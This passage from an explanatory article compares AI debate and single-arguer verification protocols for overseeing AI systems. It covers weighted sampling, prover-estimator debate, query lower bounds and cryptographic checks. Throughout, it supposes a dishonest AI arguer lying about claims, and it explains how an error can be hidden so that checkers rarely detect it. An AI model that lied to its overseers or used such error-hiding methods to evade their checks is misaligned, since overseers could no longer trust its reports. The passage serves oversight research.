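| Majority, with 66 of 99 in favour | 99 | 4 (rounded up) | 3 | 970,299 | 64 |
| Majority, with 50 of 99 in favour | 99 | 50 | 3 | 970,299 | 125,000 |
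| All 99 parts must be true | 99 | 99 | 3 | 970,299 | 970,299 |

The three-source tree was too small for the guarantee of prover-estimator debate to be useful, but 172 debates with weighted sampling give a 95% chance of catching a lie in it.

The proof assumes that the judge's answers are correct. If the judge wrongly rejected one sound leaf in 1,000, an honest arguer would lose at least one of 191 debates about 17% of the time. A developer could allow for this by counting losses, because a dishonest arguer would lose at least 1 in 64 debates on average, about 16 times as often as an honest one.

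An honest arguer wins every debate if it knows the answers to all the parts and can find a split within the limit at each level. An arguer can't make a fragile argument pass by repeating itself. Suppose it restates "the report is correct" in 99 different ways and calls for a majority vote. This split would pass the check, but if the report is wrong, all 99 statements are false, so the challenger will find an error whichever one it picks. If the report is right, the arguer has used up a round and still has to break one of the statements into smaller parts.

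### Why a cleverer search wouldn't help much

Li and colleagues also prove that their protocol asks as few questions as possible, up to a constant factor. They treat the judge and an honest challenger as a single checker that can see the whole claim tree, compute without limit, base each question on earlier answers, and exchange any number of messages with the arguer. But it can learn about the leaves only by asking for human judgements.

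Suppose every split in the tree has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ. A checker that gives the right answer with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever the human judgements are, must then ask at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d questions. For 95% reliability, the minimum is 0.9ρ^d questions.

The proof uses the block weights w_B to hide an error. We start with a tree in which every answer is right. At the top split, we choose a sensitive block at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and plan to reverse the answers to the parts in it. Each part is in the chosen block with probability at most 1/ρ. To reverse those answers, we choose a sensitive block below each part in the same way, and continue down to the leaves.

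The answer at the root has now changed, but each leaf has changed with probability at most ρ^−d. A checker that asks m questions therefore finds a changed leaf with probability at most mρ^−d. Otherwise, it gets the same answers as before and can't tell that the correct conclusion has changed. The weights w_B thus give the best way to hide an error, and the weights t_i give the best way to look for one.

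For three levels of 66-to-33 majorities, the bound is 53 questions, so the 191 debates are less than four times the minimum. The bound applies to each tree separately, so an arguer that finds a less fragile argument for the same claim may need far fewer debates.

The theorem requires every leaf to contain a different question. If all the leaves of a conjunction contained the same question, one human answer would settle them all. The proof also allows any pattern of human answers, while real judgements are often related. Someone who finds one use of a word ambiguous will probably find the next use ambiguous too. A checker that could rely on such regularities might need fewer questions.

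### What this means for halving

When an arguer claims that both halves of its argument are true, each half is a sensitive block, so ρ = 2. The weights are 1 and 1, so the challenger chooses a half by tossing a coin. Random halving is therefore a special case of the new protocol, with the same probability of finding a single flaw, 2^−d or 1/N.

With ρ = 2, the general bound gives the 0.9 × N questions already found for conjunctive arguments, so no such checker can do substantially better than reading all the leaves. Wider splits don't change this, because a conjunction split into q parts at each level has ρ = q, and q^d is again N.

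A developer who sets the limit below 2 rules out every argument that depends on two or more parts being true. A limit of 2 allows the arguer to use halving, but halving leaves a single hidden error as hard to find as before.

The bound doesn't apply to the search that found the error at step 700, because that challenger could carry out the steps itself.

The bound limits the total work of the judge and the challenger, so it also applies to doubly-efficient debate, where the judge answers only one question. The challenger in that protocol has to predict what a person would say about each step, and the bound counts those predictions as questions. Li and colleagues note that using doubly-efficient debate on a claim tree could reduce the judge's work to one question, but the debaters would then need time on the order of q^d.

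Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could make better use of what the challenger knows. The challenger can solve the same problems as the arguer and might also be able to exploit the arguer's computational limits, but a challenger that chooses at random does neither.

### How the guarantees compare

In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote that they believed guarantees for prover-estimator debate had to be averages over many questions. Three months later, four of the six researchers had found a protocol that works for the same class of arguments without averaging.

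Suppose an arguer answers 1,000 questions and lies about ten of them. Prover-estimator debate has an *average-case* guarantee, so the challenger may do badly on some of the ten lies. The new guarantee is *worst-case*, so it holds for every question. In any debate about one of the ten lies, the challenger has at least a ρ^−d chance of catching it. A developer who doubts an answer can therefore repeat the debate until the chance of missing a lie is small enough.

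The protocols also differ in what each player must know about the other. In the Stackelberg equilibrium of prover-estimator debate, the challenger adapts to a particular arguer and may lose to another. Li and colleagues call honesty a *dominant strategy* in their protocol, meaning it is the best choice whatever the opponent does. An honest arguer with a suitable argument beats every challenger, and the challenger chooses by the same method against every arguer.

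For the challenger, this description fits a long series of debates better than a single one. In a single debate, a challenger that knew where the error was could go straight to it and win more often than one that sampled at random. But after enough repetitions, a challenger that samples also wins almost every time.

| | Prover-estimator debate | Weighted sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Where the guarantee holds | On average over the questions | On every question |
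| The challenger's strategy | Matched to a particular arguer | The same for every arguer |
| What the challenger must produce | Probabilities that the arguer can't tell from the truth | Weights calculated from the agreed rule |
| A fragile but honest argument | Earns the arguer very little | Loses at once |

Li and colleagues expect training to be much more stable with a dominant strategy, though they report no experiments. The protocol can also handle splits into so many parts that the challenger in the proof for prover-estimator debate would be far too large. For the 66-to-33 majority, each paper in favour has a weight of 1/17. More complicated rules could be harder, because the linear program has a separate condition for every sensitive block. Even the 66 papers have more than a quadrillion blocks of 17, and the challenger avoids listing them only because they are all alike.

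Barnes's objection applies to both protocols. A correct proof that needs every step to be right fails the sensitivity check, just as a false argument with one hidden error does.

### Checking one system without an opponent

The challenger in weighted sampling only calculates and draws random numbers, so the judge's own computer could replace it. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) had already designed protocols with no second AI system. They point out that debate relies on two evenly matched systems, at least one of which tells the truth, and that this may not be realistic.

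Chen and colleagues' method is for programs that ask for many human judgements or look up many facts in a database. A program is *ε-robust* if its result stays the same when at most a share ε of the answers are wrong. Chen and colleagues think this is a natural condition when the answers come from people, who make mistakes anyway. A developer might make a program robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

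In their most efficient protocol for robust programs, the check goes as follows:

1. The arguer runs the program, writes down every question and answer, and sends the judge a hash of the list, so that it can't change the list later.
2. The arguer uses a cryptographic technique from 1992, Kilian's protocol, to convince the judge's computer that it has a list that matches the hash and leads to the claimed result.
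3. The judge picks 2/ε entries at random. The arguer reveals them, and the judge checks that the answers are right.

If at most a share ε of the answers are wrong, the result is still correct because the program tolerates that many errors. If more are wrong, the chance that all 2/ε randomly chosen answers the judge checks are right is at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is below 14%. For a program that tolerates 1% of wrong answers, the judge checks 200 answers, whether the program asked 10,000 questions or a million. With 500 checks, that chance falls below 1%.

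This protocol assumes that the arguer can't break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues also give a version that is secure against an arguer with unlimited computing power. It takes more rounds, and the number of human answers it needs grows with the number of stages at which earlier answers determine later questions.

Li and colleagues treat this kind of robustness as a special case of low fractional block sensitivity. If a robust program asks ℓ questions, more than εℓ answers must be wrong to change its result. Giving each answer a weight of 1/(εℓ) therefore gives every sensitive block a total weight of at least 1, and the weights of all the answers add up to 1/ε. Because the weights are equal, the judge can pick each answer with equal probability. In the drug example, this would give a 25% chance of finding a false safety claim, compared with 40% for the unequal weights.

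However, the arguer must run the whole program and record every answer, as in doubly-efficient debate. Li and colleagues' arguer has to split only the claims on the path that the debate takes, so it can defend arguments that are too long to write out. Chen and colleagues also assume that the judge has a description of the program. They leave open how to check an AI system's work on a task that nobody knows how to describe step by step.

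### Spreading one error through the whole proof

For ordinary computations, a proof can be rewritten so that random checks easily find even a single error. The rewritten proof, called a *probabilistically checkable proof*, has so much redundancy that any error affects a large part of it, so a checker who reads a few randomly chosen places will probably notice that something is wrong. Kilian's protocol relies on such proofs.

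The redundancy often comes from polynomials. Suppose that the true answers to three questions are 1, 1 and 0, and that the arguer claims they are 1, 1 and 1. The simplest curve through the true answers, at x = 1, 2 and 3, is

y = 1 − (x − 1)(x − 2)/2.

The curve through the arguer's answers is the flat line y = 1. The two lists of answers differ in only one place, but the two curves meet only at x = 1 and x = 2. At x = 10, for example, the true curve equals −35. A checker who compares the curves at one of a million points, chosen at random, would almost certainly notice the lie. In general, two different polynomials of degree D or less agree at no more than D points.

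To do this, the checker must be able to find the true value at x = 10, which isn't the answer to any of the three questions. For the steps of a computer program, a formula gives this value. For example, "a AND b" becomes a × b, which gives the right result when a and b are 0 or 1 but can also be calculated for other numbers, such as 5 and 7. The checker can translate the whole program this way because it can read the code.

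Nobody has a formula like this for human judgement. A lawyer can say whether each of three clauses in a contract is ambiguous, but the point x = 10 would correspond to a numerical mixture of the clauses, which isn't a sentence that anybody could judge. To work out a value there, we would need a formula for how the lawyer's answers depend on the text. Li and colleagues compare this to "read[ing] the code" of human judgement, and they think it implausible that these methods could be adapted to people.

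Step 3 of Chen and colleagues' protocol is needed because Kilian's protocol can show that the conclusion follows from the listed answers, but not that a person would give those answers. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025) that no efficient protocol with a single arguer works for every program that consults a black box. If the result depends on every answer being right, and the answers are random, the judge has to check all of them.

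Chen and colleagues' second method is for black boxes that do have a suitable formula. They assume that the answers come from a low-degree polynomial whose value the judge can ask for at any point, including points that don't correspond to a real question. The arguer commits to one polynomial that encodes the program's questions and another that encodes the answers. The judge picks a random point and uses one query to check that the two polynomials match there. The program doesn't have to be robust, so this works even for a conjunction in which one wrong answer would change the result.

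A database can meet this condition, because a standard formula extends its entries to all the points in between. But each new value generally depends on every entry, so the judge needs a trusted source that has processed the whole database. The method may therefore suit a fixed collection of records but not a person's opinions.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs, and use debate for claims that rest on many pieces of imperfect evidence. The researchers call it an optimistic hope that all the claims that matter fall into one of these two groups. The claim that a contract is acceptable fits neither group if it is true only when a person would approve every one of the contract's 1,000 clauses.
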